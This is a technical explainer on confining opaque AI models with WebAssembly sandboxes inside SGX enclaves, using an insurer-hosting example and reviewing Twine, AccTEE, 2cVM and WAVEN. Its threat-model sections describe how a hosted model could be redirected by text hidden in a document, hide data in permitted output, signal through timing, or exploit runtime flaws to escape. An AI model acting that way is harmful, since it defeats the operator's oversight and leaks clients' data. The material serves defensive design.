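# WebAssembly inside SGX Enclaves as a Sandbox for AI Models Their Operator Cannot Inspect

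## The parties, the enclave and the bytecode sandbox

Running WebAssembly inside an Intel SGX enclave lets someone run a program on another party's computer when neither trusts the other. WebAssembly (Wasm) is a portable bytecode, a compact instruction format that a program called the runtime executes or translates for the processor. A Wasm program can access only its own memory and call only the functions that the runtime gives it. Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a processor feature that creates enclaves, regions of memory closed to the operating system and the machine's administrator. Putting the runtime and the bytecode inside an enclave creates a two-way sandbox, in which Wasm's restrictions protect the machine from the program and the enclave protects the program and its data from the machine. Whether this arrangement can confine an AI model that the machine's operator cannot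 examine depends on several claims, some about the hardware and some about the model.

### Who hides what from whom

Suppose an insurer runs a language model on its own servers. A developer at another firm trained the model and wants to keep its weights (the billions of learned numbers that determine its output) secret. Independent brokers send the model questions about claims, often with a client's medical history attached, and would prefer that neither company read them. The insurer is the operator, the developer is the model owner, and each broker is a data owner.

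*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, divides the roles in nearly the same way. The model owner wants the weights and architecture hidden from the other two parties, and the data owner wants the same for prompts and replies. The operator wants to host the service and assure the others that it can see neither the model nor the data. Our insurer also worries that the model might damage its network or pass its files to someone else.

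Ordinary encryption protects weights only in storage and in transit, because a processor has to decrypt them to compute with them. Cohere's *Security Model*, the documentation of an AI company's encrypted hosting product, says that whoever supplies the computer can usually read whatever is in its memory. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this problem by computing on data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for AI inference at scale.

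Companies now sell products for situations close to the insurer's. NVIDIA, the chip maker, publishes a reference architecture in which the model arrives at the customer's site encrypted. A key service checks evidence about the hardware and software there, and only then releases the key that makes the weights readable inside protected memory. The older alternatives each leave one side exposed, because either the customer has to send its prompts to the developer's web service or the developer has to release the weights for the customer to run on its own machines. In May 2026 NVIDIA announced that Google's Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell servers under this kind of protection, with SpaceXAI's models to follow. These systems rely on protected GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, rather than SGX.

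NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the operator as a party that must not have unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted runtime memory. It also lists threats the design doesn't cover, including "a malicious guest image supplied by the model provider", physical attacks, and side channels, which are leaks through timing and other physical effects of a computation. The insurer can still stop the model at any time by cutting the power or blocking the network. But it lacks assurance about what the developer has packed inside, and a bytecode sandbox might fill that gap.

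### Two senses of "cannot inspect"

The insurer might be unable to inspect the model for two different reasons. Encryption may lock it out, because the weights, prompts, replies and all intermediate results are in memory that the processor stops it from reading. Or the model may be opaque, meaning that even with all the weights in plain form, the insurer cannot tell from them what the model will do with an unusual claim. A decryption key would solve only the first problem.

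*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, contrasts agents with ordinary cloud services. The logic of an ordinary cloud service is deterministic code, fixed when it is compiled. An agent, a model that plans and uses tools over several steps, takes its direction partly from the data it reads, so a sentence in a retrieved document can redirect what it does next. This helps to explain opacity, because reading an agent's code in advance tells an operator much less than reading a payroll service's code would.

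The enclave locks the insurer out of the model's weights. If weights were as legible as source code, this would remove the best safety check available, but they are largely opaque, so the insurer loses less. The loss is still real, because an operator that holds the weights can run the model offline on as many test cases as it likes, record its internal states, or give it to an outside auditor, while a locked-out operator can do only what the interface allows. Claims about encryption, enclaves and attestation therefore concern the lock-out, but a claim that some set of rules makes the model safe to host must also hold for an opaque model.

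### What an SGX enclave does

SGX is one kind of trusted execution environment (TEE). The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines a TEE as an environment that provides "a level of assurance" about the confidentiality and integrity of data and the integrity of code. In *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*, Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025) keep that definition and add that the environment must rely on hardware support. They assume an adversary who controls the operating system, the firmware and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). Their model excludes bugs in the protected program. It also excludes denial of service, because whoever runs a machine can switch it off.

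An enclave is a protected region inside a single process. According to the Linux kernel's documentation page *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)*, a processor thread can enter the region only at a fixed set of entry points. The processor blocks access from outside and encrypts the contents before they leave its cache for main memory. The enclave's pages are stored in the enclave page cache (EPC), an area of physical memory that the firmware reserves.

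Older processors capped the EPC at 256 MB. In a support article last reviewed in June 2026, Intel gives 512 GB per processor socket for its Xeon 6 server chips. To reach this size, Intel dropped the tree of hashes over enclave memory that let older chips detect any page someone had altered or replaced with an earlier copy, because the tree did not scale. The support article still describes the EPC as integrity-protected, while *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)* lists integrity and replay attacks as unmitigated on the newer chips. Both can be right if Intel means tampering by software, against which the newer design has separate measures, and the kernel's developers mean physical tampering with the memory. The difference matters to the developer in the example because the insurer has the server in its own building.

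The outside program starts work in the enclave with an enclave call (ECall), and the enclave requests work outside with an out call (OCall). An enclave cannot use the operating system directly, so it often needs OCalls, for example to write a file or send a packet. In its *SGX Developer Guide* (2023), Intel warns enclave developers that the untrusted outside program decides which ECalls to make and in what order. That program can also observe and change whatever crosses the enclave boundary, and it may falsely report that it has written a file. Each crossing also takes time, a median of 14,170 processor cycles according to Ménétrey, Pasin and colleagues in *A Comprehensive Trusted Runtime for WebAssembly with Intel SGX* (2023).

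This barrier works in only one direction, which is its most important property for the insurer. Outside software cannot read enclave memory, but code inside an enclave may access ordinary memory outside it, as *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)* states. Intel built SGX to protect an enclave from its surroundings. An operator that loads a stranger's native code into an enclave is therefore hosting a program that nobody can inspect but that can access the operator's ordinary memory.

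The trusted computing base (TCB) of a security claim is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. An enclave's TCB includes the processor and all the code in the enclave, but not the operating system. Intel advises developers to keep the enclave small because a bug in one component may compromise everything else inside.

### Attestation

Attestation helps the developer decide whether to send its decryption key to a remote machine. When an enclave loads, the processor computes a hash of its contents, called the measurement. The measurement is signed with a key derived from a secret inside the chip, and an outside service confirms that the signature comes from a genuine SGX processor.

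In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the enclave then sends the signed document and a temporary public key to the key service. The service checks the document against its release policy and encrypts the key to the model weights so that only this enclave can decrypt it. A broker can use the same mechanism with its clients. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes attestations as certificates that a client can check before sending a prompt and that outside auditors can review later.

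The parties also depend on whoever wrote this software. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* lists that supplier as a separate role from the model provider, the data owner and the platform operator. If the supplier's key-release code is faulty, the weights can reach an enclave that nobody approved.

A valid attestation identifies code but does not show whether the code is good. In this design, it does not identify the model either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the enclave program to be a generic loader that holds no secrets and receives the weights as data, so that one program can serve many models. The developer could then swap one model for another without changing the measurement. For the attestation to identify the model, the loader has to hash what it loads and add the hash to the signed statement. Twine, the runtime that Ménétrey and colleagues built, does this for the Wasm code it receives.

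The insurer, as operator, has one advantage over the remote parties. SGX loads enclave code unencrypted by default, so the insurer can read the loader before it starts, but it cannot see the encrypted material that arrives afterwards.

### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

A confidential virtual machine, such as one built on Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, puts the whole guest inside the protected boundary, including its operating system. Existing applications run without modification, and Michaud and colleagues credit this usability for the lead that confidential virtual machines have over enclaves in the cloud. The TCB is larger, however, because it includes the guest's operating system, and a bug anywhere in that system can undermine the security guarantee.

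Wang, Ji and colleagues argue in *WAVEN* (2025), a study of Wasm memory in enclaves, that SGX will last nonetheless. Intel withdrew it from desktop chips but keeps it on servers, and TDX uses SGX enclaves for attestation. For a host that worries about its guest, however, a confidential virtual machine has an advantage, because the hypervisor still limits what the guest can reach. An enclave shares a process with ordinary code and needs something else to confine it.

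Both technologies protect the main processor's memory, but large models do most of their work on GPUs. GPU confidential computing extends the protection to the GPU, which keeps decrypted data in its own closed memory, disables debugging features and produces its own attestation. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a current system that joins 72 GPUs and 36 processors into one protected domain. A GPU without these features can still extend a TEE on the main processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, because the data travel to the GPU unencrypted.

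### How Wasm holds a program in

A Wasm program, or module, usually begins as source code in a language such as C or Rust, which a compiler turns into bytecode. The module keeps its data in a linear memory, one contiguous block of bytes. Wang and colleagues describe the usual form, in which addresses are 32-bit numbers, enough for 4 GiB. Each address is an offset from the start of the block. When a module reads address 1,000, the runtime adds 1,000 to the block's starting position and makes sure the result falls inside the block. On most machines the runtime can mark the surrounding memory as inaccessible, so that the hardware catches stray accesses with almost no slowdown. SGX enclaves do not support that method, so the runtime has to compare addresses in software, which is slower.

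Confining a program's data would achieve little if the program could jump to arbitrary machine code, so Wasm uses structured control flow. A branch can lead only to places that the enclosing block of code defines, and a call can reach only functions that the runtime has listed in a table. When the program picks the target of a call while it runs, the runtime also checks that the function has the expected type. Return addresses sit on a stack that the module cannot write to. A programming error can still corrupt the module's own data, because its entire linear memory is writable, but the damage cannot spread outside that memory.

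On its own, a module can only compute. Anything else it does goes through imported functions, and whoever configures the runtime decides which ones to supply. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is the standard set, with functions for files, network connections, clocks and random numbers. Michaud and colleagues explain that WASI is capability-based, meaning a program has no access to a resource until someone explicitly grants it. A grant can be narrow, such as one directory or one range of network addresses. In an enclave, many WASI calls end in an OCall, so the runtime sits between the module and the host, where the insurer would want to control what passes.

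A runtime can execute the bytecode in three ways. An interpreter reads and executes the instructions one at a time, which is slow. A just-in-time compiler translates them into machine code when the program loads or while it runs. An ahead-of-time (AOT) compiler translates them beforehand, so the runtime only has to load the result. Ménétrey and colleagues chose AOT for Twine because it gives near-native speed and keeps the compiler out of the enclave, where it would enlarge the TCB.

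That choice has a drawback for the host: in compiled code, the compiler inserts the address checks as machine instructions, and a faulty or dishonest compiler could leave them out. If the developer compiles the module and the insurer receives only machine code, the insurer must either trust the developer's compiler or have some way to verify its output.

### The argument in five premises

Twine and an earlier system, AccTEE, showed that ordinary software can run in a WebAssembly sandbox inside an SGX enclave. Extending this to the insurer's case requires arguing that an operator can host a model it has never examined and still know the limits of what that model can do. The argument needs five premises.

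1. **The guest can leave the Wasm sandbox only through its granted interface.** This is the insurer's protection. It requires a runtime and a compiler without exploitable bugs, which Ménétrey and colleagues assume in their threat model and do not try to prove. The premise is about the sandbox and says nothing about what the model is like, so it can be true of a completely opaque one.

2. **The host cannot read or alter the enclave, and attestation reports truthfully what runs there.** The developer and the brokers depend on this premise, and it is the one that locks the insurer out. It is also the premise that physical attacks threaten most directly.

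3. **Knowing the attested rules can stand in for inspecting the model.** The rules are the enclave program and the permissions it enforces. This premise concerns both senses of "cannot inspect", because the rules have to make up for the lock-out and have to work on an opaque model. People who build these systems disagree about how much the parties must know. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the enclave's source code open to audit, with a way to show that the running program matches it. NVIDIA holds that parties can in practice agree on signed software, network paths and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's source, though it allows that high-assurance deployments may need more. An insurer that settles for the lighter version is relying on the fingerprint of a program it may never have read.

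4. **The weights and the computation really sit inside both layers.** This is a claim about location. If the model runs on a GPU, the Wasm module may be no more than a small program that forwards requests to it. The first two premises could then both be true and have almost no bearing on the model.

5. **Rules on the interface limit what the model can reveal and cause.** Isolation stops code from reaching memory outside its own. Confinement is a stronger property, since it also stops the code from passing information out. The insurer needs confinement, and its difficulty is mainly the model's opacity. Every reply to a broker is permitted output, whatever the model has put into it. Tool calls, in which a model asks outside software to send an email or run code, stretch the premise further, because the tools themselves are often outside the protected boundary, as Forough and colleagues point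 out.

The second and fifth premises conflict in practice. If the brokers encrypt their prompts all the way into the enclave, the insurer cannot read the traffic it most wants to check for leaks. It could filter the replies inside the enclave, as part of the attested rules, but then it has to trust the filter's decisions without seeing the cases. Putting the filter outside the enclave would let the insurer read the brokers' medical files.

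## How a two-way sandbox is built

All five premises depend on a sandbox that works in both directions. Researchers have built several, mostly for cloud billing, databases and finance rather than AI. Their designs show how the two layers fit together and how much each team had to assume about the guest.

### What makes a sandbox two-way

A two-way sandbox must protect host and guest from each other. It must also prevent either party from altering it without the other noticing, a requirement that Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues (2019) set in *AccTEE*. Otherwise the insurer, which runs the machine, could install a runtime that copies every prompt to disk. Attestation meets this requirement if the sandbox's code is public, because each party can then compute the measurement it expects and compare it with the one the processor reports.

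Wasm alone is a one-way sandbox because it confines the module but lets the host read all of the module's linear memory. An SGX enclave alone blocks the host from accessing its memory but does not confine the code inside it.

A library operating system in an enclave is less of a two-way sandbox than it looks. Enclave code cannot make system calls, so an ordinary Linux program will not run there unmodified. A library operating system solves this by supplying the kernel's services as code inside the enclave. *QuanShield*, a 2023 paper on side-channel defences, lists several such systems and builds its own defence on one of them, SGX-LKL.

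*SGX-LKL* (Priebe, Muthukumaran and colleagues, 2019) puts a complete library version of Linux into the enclave, including its file system and network stack, which leaves only seven kinds of call to the host. It encrypts the data passing through these calls and disguises how they are used, for example by sending dummy packets so that traffic between trusted machines stays constant. Training a model with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, took 21% longer under this protection.

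All of this protects the guest, but the seven calls do not protect the insurer, because native code in the enclave can bypass them and access ordinary memory directly. Ménétrey and colleagues therefore say that SGX-LKL offers no sandboxing, and add that its Linux library makes the TCB large.

### From MiniBox to AccTEE

*MiniBox* (Li, McCune and colleagues, 2014) presented what it called the first two-way sandbox for native x86 code, the machine code of ordinary PCs and servers. SGX processors were not yet on sale, so MiniBox combined a one-way sandbox for the application with a hypervisor that kept the application's memory and the operating system's memory apart. It was meant for cloud platforms, where a provider fears its customers' programs and customers fear the provider's operating system. Both had to trust the hypervisor. SGX later moved the hypervisor's job into the processor.

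AccTEE's novelty was its meter. It was probably not the first two-way sandbox to combine SGX with Wasm, although Goltzsche and colleagues believed it was. According to *WebAssembly and Security* (2024), a review of the field, Qiang and colleagues combined the two in 2018, and Michaud and colleagues list a system from that year, Se-Lambda, that fits the description.

The meter addresses a billing problem. A cloud provider cannot see how much work a program does inside an enclave, and the customer has no reason to trust figures the provider collects outside it. Billing by SGX's trusted time would not solve this, because it counts only whole seconds and the host can delay the reply. A dishonest provider could therefore inflate the measured time and overcharge.

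AccTEE counts Wasm instructions instead. The customer first compiles its program to Wasm. An instrumentation enclave then adds a counter to the program and inserts code at the end of each basic block (a run of instructions with one entrance and one exit) to raise the counter by the number of instructions in the block. The enclave also signs a statement that it produced the modified program. An accounting enclave on the provider's machine checks this statement, runs the program and issues the usage log. Both parties can audit the code of the two enclaves and verify through attestation that the enclaves are running it.

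Wasm prevents the customer's program from turning the counter back. The counter is a global variable, and any instruction that changes a global variable must identify it at compile time. The instrumentation step picks a name that the program does not use, so only the inserted code can change the count. Memory is easier to meter because linear memory can grow but never shrink, so its final size is also its peak. The runtime measures input and output by adding up the bytes that pass through the functions it provides.

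The result is an agreed count that only approximates the processor time used. AccTEE gives instructions different weights because most take fewer than 10 processor cycles, while a few, such as square roots, take more than 50. But no fixed weight suits memory reads and writes. Goltzsche and colleagues found that random reads from a large memory took up to 1,700 times as long as sequential ones.

In the applications Goltzsche and colleagues tested, accounting with all optimisations on added at most 10% to running time. For one of these, an image classifier, simple counting added 34% and optimised counting inside SGX added 4%. These figures exclude the slowdown from running Wasm inside SGX, which even without accounting took on average 2.1 times as long as native code across a suite of 29 numerical programs. The prototype ran the instrumentation step outside an enclave, so it did not demonstrate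 the full chain of trust they designed.

An insurer with such a meter could learn how many instructions the developer's model had executed and how many bytes it had sent, but nothing about what the bytes meant.

### The parts of Twine

AccTEE ran its Wasm code in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, on top of SGX-LKL, a library version of Linux. Everyone who relied on the sandbox therefore had to trust both. In *TWINE* (2021), Ménétrey, Pasin and colleagues aimed for a much smaller body of trusted code, and in 2023 they extended it with secure networking and attestation for the guest.

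Twine's core is the Wasm runtime, which sits entirely inside the enclave. Ménétrey and colleagues compared six runtimes and chose the WebAssembly Micro Runtime (WAMR). It already worked with SGX, and the version for AOT-compiled code takes only about 50 KiB. The enclave exposes a single ECall, which starts the Wasm program. The program can arrive over an encrypted channel after attestation, so a developer can hide its code as well as its weights from the insurer.

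The WASI layer surrounds the runtime and handles every request the module makes to the outside. WAMR's original layer passed most requests straight to the untrusted operating system without encryption. Twine uses a protected implementation where Intel's toolkit provides one, and otherwise forwards requests to the host and checks the replies. For instance, the host supplies the time, and the WASI layer checks that each value is later than the one before. This stops the clock from running backwards but doesn't ensure that the time is correct. Whoever builds the enclave can also disable the forwarded functions.

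Twine stores files with Intel's protected file system, a library that encrypts data inside the enclave before writing it to disk. It uses the host's network software for network traffic but encrypts the content inside the enclave. Whoever launches the enclave can list the ranges of internet addresses that the module may contact. In a stricter configuration, the module can reach the network only through a web library with a list of approved destinations. Ménétrey and colleagues describe this library as part of the Wasm module, so an insurer that distrusts the module's author would want the runtime to hold the list instead.

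The last part is attestation. When the module requests proof of its identity, the runtime combines the module's hash with any data the module supplies, such as a public key, and has SGX sign the result. The design also calls for including a hash of the security policy in the signed statement. A broker could then check which runtime and module were running and whether the module had network access.

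### One file write

If the model in the insurer's enclave saves a summary of a client's medical history to a file, the text passes through five stages on its way to the disk.

1. The module puts the text in its linear memory and calls the WASI function for writing. Only code inside the enclave can read the text at this stage.

2. The WASI layer checks whether the module has permission to write to that file, and refuses if it does not. This layer has access to the unencrypted text, so a content filter could operate here, but Twine does not include one.

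3. Intel's library, still inside the enclave, encrypts the text in blocks of 4 KiB. It arranges the blocks in a tree, where each node holds the keys and integrity tags for the nodes below it. In Twine the file's key comes from the enclave's signature and secrets in the processor, so the same enclave on another machine could not open the file.

4. An OCall hands the encrypted blocks to ordinary code outside the enclave. From here on the insurer can see the file's name, its approximate size and the time of each access. It can also refuse the write or falsely report success.

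5. The operating system stores the blocks on disk. The insurer can delete the file or replace it with an older copy, and the library cannot tell an old copy from the latest one. If the insurer alters a block, however, the integrity check fails when the enclave next reads it.

The insurer can prevent the write by denying permission in advance or by blocking it outside the enclave, but it can never see what the model wrote, which is what the brokers want. If the insurer suspects that the model is storing data it shouldn't, it can check only the file's name, size and access times.

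### What Twine costs

Ménétrey and colleagues measured the slowdown with SQLite, a widely used database program, on an older processor with 93 MiB of usable EPC. They let the database grow from 1 MiB to 175 MiB, past that limit. The table gives median running times as multiples of the time native SQLite takes outside an enclave.

| Operation | Wasm, no enclave | SGX-LKL, below EPC limit | SGX-LKL, above EPC limit | Twine, below EPC limit | Twine, above EPC limit |
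|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert, in memory | 1.9 | 2.9 | 16.3 | 4.3 | 10.4 |
| Insert, on disk | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Sequential read, in memory | 1.4 | 2.0 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Sequential read, on disk | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Random read, in memory | 1.3 | 2.3 | 17.6 | 2.9 | 17.6 |
| Random read, on disk | 1.3 | 20.4 | 22.7 | 18.3 | 20.1 |

Wasm alone never doubles the running time. Running time rises most when an in-memory database outgrows the EPC and the system has to encrypt pages and swap them out. Random reads then take 17.6 times as long as they do natively, up from 2.9 times. SGX-LKL runs native code and slows down by the same factor, so the cause is the enclave's memory rather than the bytecode. Newer server chips have a far larger EPC, but a large enough database can still outgrow it.

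Twine's results for databases on disk include a change to Intel's file library that made random reads 4.1 times faster. Part of the gain came from no longer erasing decrypted blocks when the library discards them. Ménétrey and colleagues reasoned that nobody can read what remains because SGX protects enclave memory. But if an attacker found a way to read that memory, it could contain fragments of old files.

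Credora, which scores the credit of cryptocurrency borrowers, used Twine to process clients' trading positions. Combining 522 client entries took 3 minutes 23 seconds without Twine and 4 minutes 51 seconds with it, or 43% longer. Ménétrey and colleagues traced most of the delay to a JSON library that uses a lot of memory. Fetching data from exchanges ranged from 30% slower to 17% faster with Twine, which they attributed to variation in the exchanges' servers. Credora found the slowdown acceptable, but it sponsored the research and employed two of the paper's authors.

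Credora uses Twine to solve a problem like the insurer's. The company keeps its scoring program secret, so clients cannot check it. They can, however, read the open-source runtime that confines the program and use attestation to confirm that this runtime is the one in use. Clients therefore know the rules the program must follow instead of knowing the program itself, as the third premise requires.

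### An honest-but-curious guest

Twine's protection depends on its designers' assumptions about attackers. For hosted applications, they assume "an honest-but-curious adversary". They also assume that Wasm's specification and implementation "are sane and do not present vulnerabilities", and so take the first of the five premises as given. They call side-channel attacks "beyond the scope of this work".

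An honest-but-curious party follows the rules but tries to learn whatever it can. Such a guest might study data it should not, but it would not try to break out of the runtime. The assumption fits poorly with the paper's stated goal of controlling data leaks "even from malicious TEE service providers". Other designers assumed worse behaviour. Li and colleagues aimed to protect the operating system from a misbehaving application. Goltzsche and colleagues treated both parties as "powerful attackers, that can behave arbitrarily", although they too trusted SGX and excluded side channels.

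The mild assumption is reasonable for Credora's scoring program, which does what its programmers wrote. It is harder to apply to an AI model, because the guest then has two parts. The inference program is ordinary code that carries out the model's arithmetic, and it treats the weights as data. Weights cannot make the processor execute instructions that the inference program does not contain. If the developer wrote this program honestly and without exploitable bugs, it will not attack the runtime, whatever the model has learned to do.

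The insurer has no guarantee of that honesty. If the model can write code and run it inside the sandbox, the program and the weights are also no longer separate. Some of the guest's instructions then come from the model, and a sentence hidden in a broker's document can influence them. Nobody can review those instructions beforehand, so nobody can promise that they will be honest. A model skilled at finding software flaws would fit this threat model especially poorly.

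The guest must also be trustworthy in how it uses the access it is given. A scoring program with access to one network address sends scores there, but a model with the same access could send anything the format allows. Twine limits which channels the guest has, but its threat model largely assumes that the guest will not misuse them.

Leaving out side channels exposes both sides. The insurer could try to learn about the weights from the enclave's timing and memory traffic, and a hostile guest could signal to someone outside by varying its own timing. Ménétrey and colleagues say that applications in the enclave must resist side-channel attacks themselves. The defence therefore depends on the developer's inference program, which the insurer and the brokers may never see.

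### Enarx, Veracruz, WaTZ and 2cVM

Several other projects run Wasm inside a TEE, and most of them use hardware other than SGX. The evidence on their upkeep is uneven.

| System | Protected hardware | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twine | Intel SGX | Running existing programs unmodified | Merged into WAMR |
| Enarx | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | One runtime for several kinds of TEE | Limited maintenance since 2023 |
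| Veracruz | AWS Nitro Enclaves, Arm CCA | Joint computation on private data | Research project; current upkeep unclear |
| WaTZ | Arm TrustZone | Small devices | Research project; current upkeep unclear |
| 2cVM | AMD SEV-SNP | Joint computation among distrustful parties | Prototype published in June 2026 |

Twine is the most likely of these projects to last, because its code is now part of a general-purpose runtime. Michaud and colleagues rate it as industrial, and Enarx, Veracruz and WaTZ as research. Those ratings describe maturity, not whether anyone still maintains the code.

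Enarx runs a Wasm runtime on a small custom kernel so that the same program can run on Intel or AMD processors. Profian, the company behind it, closed in 2023, and the services that Enarx relied on to distribute and verify programs went offline. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts et al., 2026) calls Enarx "impractical to deploy today". Attestation often depends on outside services, so an operator's sandbox can become unusable when the company that runs them shuts down.

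Veracruz is a framework for writing new programs that process several parties' private data, and it gives each program a file system that exists only in memory. *WaTZ* (Ménétrey, Pasin and colleagues, 2022) brings Wasm to TrustZone, the protected area in many Arm chips. TrustZone has no attestation of its own, so the team designed a protocol for it and checked it with formal verification tools. Programs ran at about half native speed. Wasm runtimes outside the protected area were about as slow, which suggests that most of the slowdown came from the bytecode.

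2cVM fits the insurer's situation better than the other three. It puts a Wasm runtime inside a confidential virtual machine and uses the WebAssembly Component Model, an extension of Wasm that divides a program into components. Each component has its own memory and can interact with the others only through declared functions. The developer could supply one component and the insurer another, while the brokers supplied data. 2cVM separates these guests from one another as well as from the host, whereas AccTEE and Twine mainly separate one guest from its host.

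The parties first agree on a Commitment Manifest, a document that lists the participants, the components, the permitted connections between them and who may receive each output. One party loads the manifest into the virtual machine, and a program called the attestation agent rejects any later change. Each party checks signed evidence about the hardware, the software and the manifest before it sends anything. The agent quarantines each component on arrival and lets it run only if the manifest allows every system function it requests.

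The virtual machine also gives the insurer a second barrier that Twine lacks, because the hypervisor would still contain a guest that escaped the Wasm sandbox. The other participants would be more exposed, since their code and data are in the same virtual machine.

Thijsman and colleagues timed 5,000 runs of a small AI model that recognises handwritten digits. The runs took 2.40 seconds as native code in an ordinary virtual machine and 2.75 seconds under 2cVM's two layers, a 14% increase. But the native program was compiled without aggressive floating-point optimisations. A version that used them took 1.49 seconds, even inside a confidential virtual machine. Wasm rules out these optimisations because it requires arithmetic to give the same result on every machine. For a developer who would normally use them, Wasm makes the job take about 1.8 times as long.

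The prototype is not ready for the insurer to use. Nobody has formally audited it, its connections lack encryption, and it does not verify the identity of participants who submit code or data. Thijsman and colleagues describe its isolation guarantee as "one of access control, not information-flow control". The manifest determines which component may produce output and who receives it, but a component with that permission could hide secret data in its output. Thijsman and colleagues suggest adding attested filter components in future work to check outputs before release.

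## Protecting the host from the guest

AccTEE, Twine and 2cVM all depend on a Wasm runtime to confine the guest, and the first of the five premises is that it will. With Twine, the insurer has a lot to lose if this premise is false, because SGX puts no second barrier between the guest and the insurer's own software.

### What an enclave can reach

When a program uses a memory address, the processor translates it into a location in physical memory, and SGX adds a check to this step. *Stockade* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for redesigned enclaves, explains that the processor keeps a table of which enclave owns each protected page and refuses access from anywhere else. SGX has no such check on an enclave's access to memory outside it, so an enclave can use the rest of its process's memory, subject only to the operating system's limits.

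The enclave therefore can't reach other processes on the insurer's server. But it shares its process with the ordinary program that started it, which may hold passwords, open files and network connections. The insurer also can't scan the enclave for malicious code, as it could with any other program. Researchers have published attacks by malicious enclaves and defences against them, including SGXJail and SGXLock, two defences that Wang and colleagues review.

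The insurer can limit the damage without new hardware by running the enclave in its own process with few privileges and having the operating system filter that process's system calls. SGXJail does this with seccomp, a Linux feature that blocks system calls by type and arguments. Park and colleagues object that a filter outside the enclave is vulnerable to attacks that raise a process's privileges. This is a fair objection to using the filter alone, but a filter used alongside Wasm adds little overhead and keeps working if the Wasm sandbox fails.

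### A legal and an illegal memory access

Wasm confines programs by software fault isolation, which adds checks to a program's instructions to keep its memory accesses and jumps within bounds. Google's Native Client did this for x86 code before Wasm existed. Wang and colleagues trace the combination of Wasm and SGX back to Ryoan, a 2016 system that ran Native Client inside an enclave.

A Wasm page has 65,536 bytes, so a module with two pages of linear memory has 131,072 bytes, with addresses from 0 to 131,071. Suppose the runtime has placed this block at location 5,000,000 in the memory of the process.

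If the module reads four bytes starting at address 100,000, the last byte is at 100,003, well inside the block. The runtime adds the block's starting location, 5,000,000, and reads from 5,100,000.

Suppose a module's memory is a block of 131,072 bytes starting at location 5,000,000. If the module reads four bytes starting at address 131,070, the last two are outside the block. The runtime compares the end of the read with the size of the block and stops the module. Without this check, the module would receive two bytes of whatever came next, which might be another guest's data or the runtime's own. The module can't reach anything below location 5,000,000, because Wasm addresses count from the start of the block and are never negative.

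Calls go through similar checks. Suppose a module with a 40-entry function table makes an indirect call, whose target is chosen while the module runs. If the call specifies entry 12 and a function that takes two integers, the runtime checks that the entry exists and that its function has this type. A call to entry 57 would fail the first check, and the call to entry 12 would fail the second if the function there took a single floating-point number.

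These protections confine the module but do little to prevent attacks within it. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Lehmann and others, in which malicious input overwrote constants in a vulnerable module's memory and made it write arbitrary files on the host. The module stayed inside its sandbox and wrote the files through WASI calls it was permitted to make. For the insurer, this means that an inference program without malicious code can still misuse its permissions if it has a memory bug and a broker sends it a malicious document. Narrow permissions, such as access to a single directory, limit the harm.

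### Bounds checks inside SGX

Inside SGX, the runtime can't rely on the hardware to catch out-of-bounds accesses. WAMR's compiler therefore inserts a bounds check before every memory access when it compiles code for an enclave.

Wang and colleagues measured the overhead of the checks with STREAM, a benchmark that moves large arrays through memory. In three of its four tests, the checks reduced WAMR's bandwidth to 63 to 64% of what it was without them. The fourth test copies a whole array with a single Wasm instruction, which needs only one check, and bandwidth fell by about 1%. Most programs spend less of their time on memory than STREAM does. Park and colleagues cite an average slowdown of 12.43% and a maximum of 24.89% for another system that confines enclave code in software.

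Park and colleagues warn that software checks of this kind are also potentially vulnerable to Spectre attacks. A processor may predict the result of a comparison and continue executing before the comparison finishes, and Spectre attacks exploit these predictions.

### Page tables for guests who distrust each other

An operator may want several guests in one enclave, because creating enclaves is slow. Wang and colleagues cite a measurement in which reusing an enclave was on average 159 times faster than creating a new one. Their system, WAVEN, is meant for a platform where some users supply data and others supply programs to process it. Wang and colleagues assume that any of these users, and the platform's owner, may be malicious and may collude. Users can audit the platform's published source code and use attestation to confirm that the platform is running that code. WAVEN doesn't defend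 against side channels.

WAVEN replaces the single block of memory with pages that can be anywhere in the enclave. Each module has a 512 KiB page table, whose 65,536 entries record where each page is. If a module reads address 200,000, the runtime divides by the page size and gets page 3 with a remainder of 3,392. It then looks up the location of page 3 in the table and adds 3,392. An operating system does the same for ordinary programs with the processor's help, but WAVEN has to do it in software.

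The page table also makes bounds checks unnecessary. Every entry that doesn't correspond to a real page points to an exception page, an empty page that belongs to the same module. An illegal access lands there and can't touch data outside the module. Standard Wasm would stop the faulty program, but here it continues with meaningless values, and the operator gets no sign that anything went wrong.

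A memory access that begins near the end of a page could run past it, so WAVEN adds seven spare bytes to each page, enough for the largest ordinary access of eight bytes. A program whose access crosses a page boundary gets a wrong result but stays isolated. None of the 30 test programs crossed a page boundary this way. WAVEN leaves out SIMD instructions, which handle several numbers at once and often use wider accesses. Fast inference code on a CPU normally relies on these instructions, so WAVEN would need further work to suit it.

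The main gain for guests who distrust each other is controlled sharing. Standard Wasm lets a module export its whole memory or none of it, and any module that imports the memory can also write to it. WAVEN can map the same page into several modules, and it gives each module one table for reading and another for writing. A read-only page has a normal entry in the reading table, but its entry in the writing table points to the exception page. A data supplier could therefore let ten programs use one copy of a dataset without letting any of them change it.

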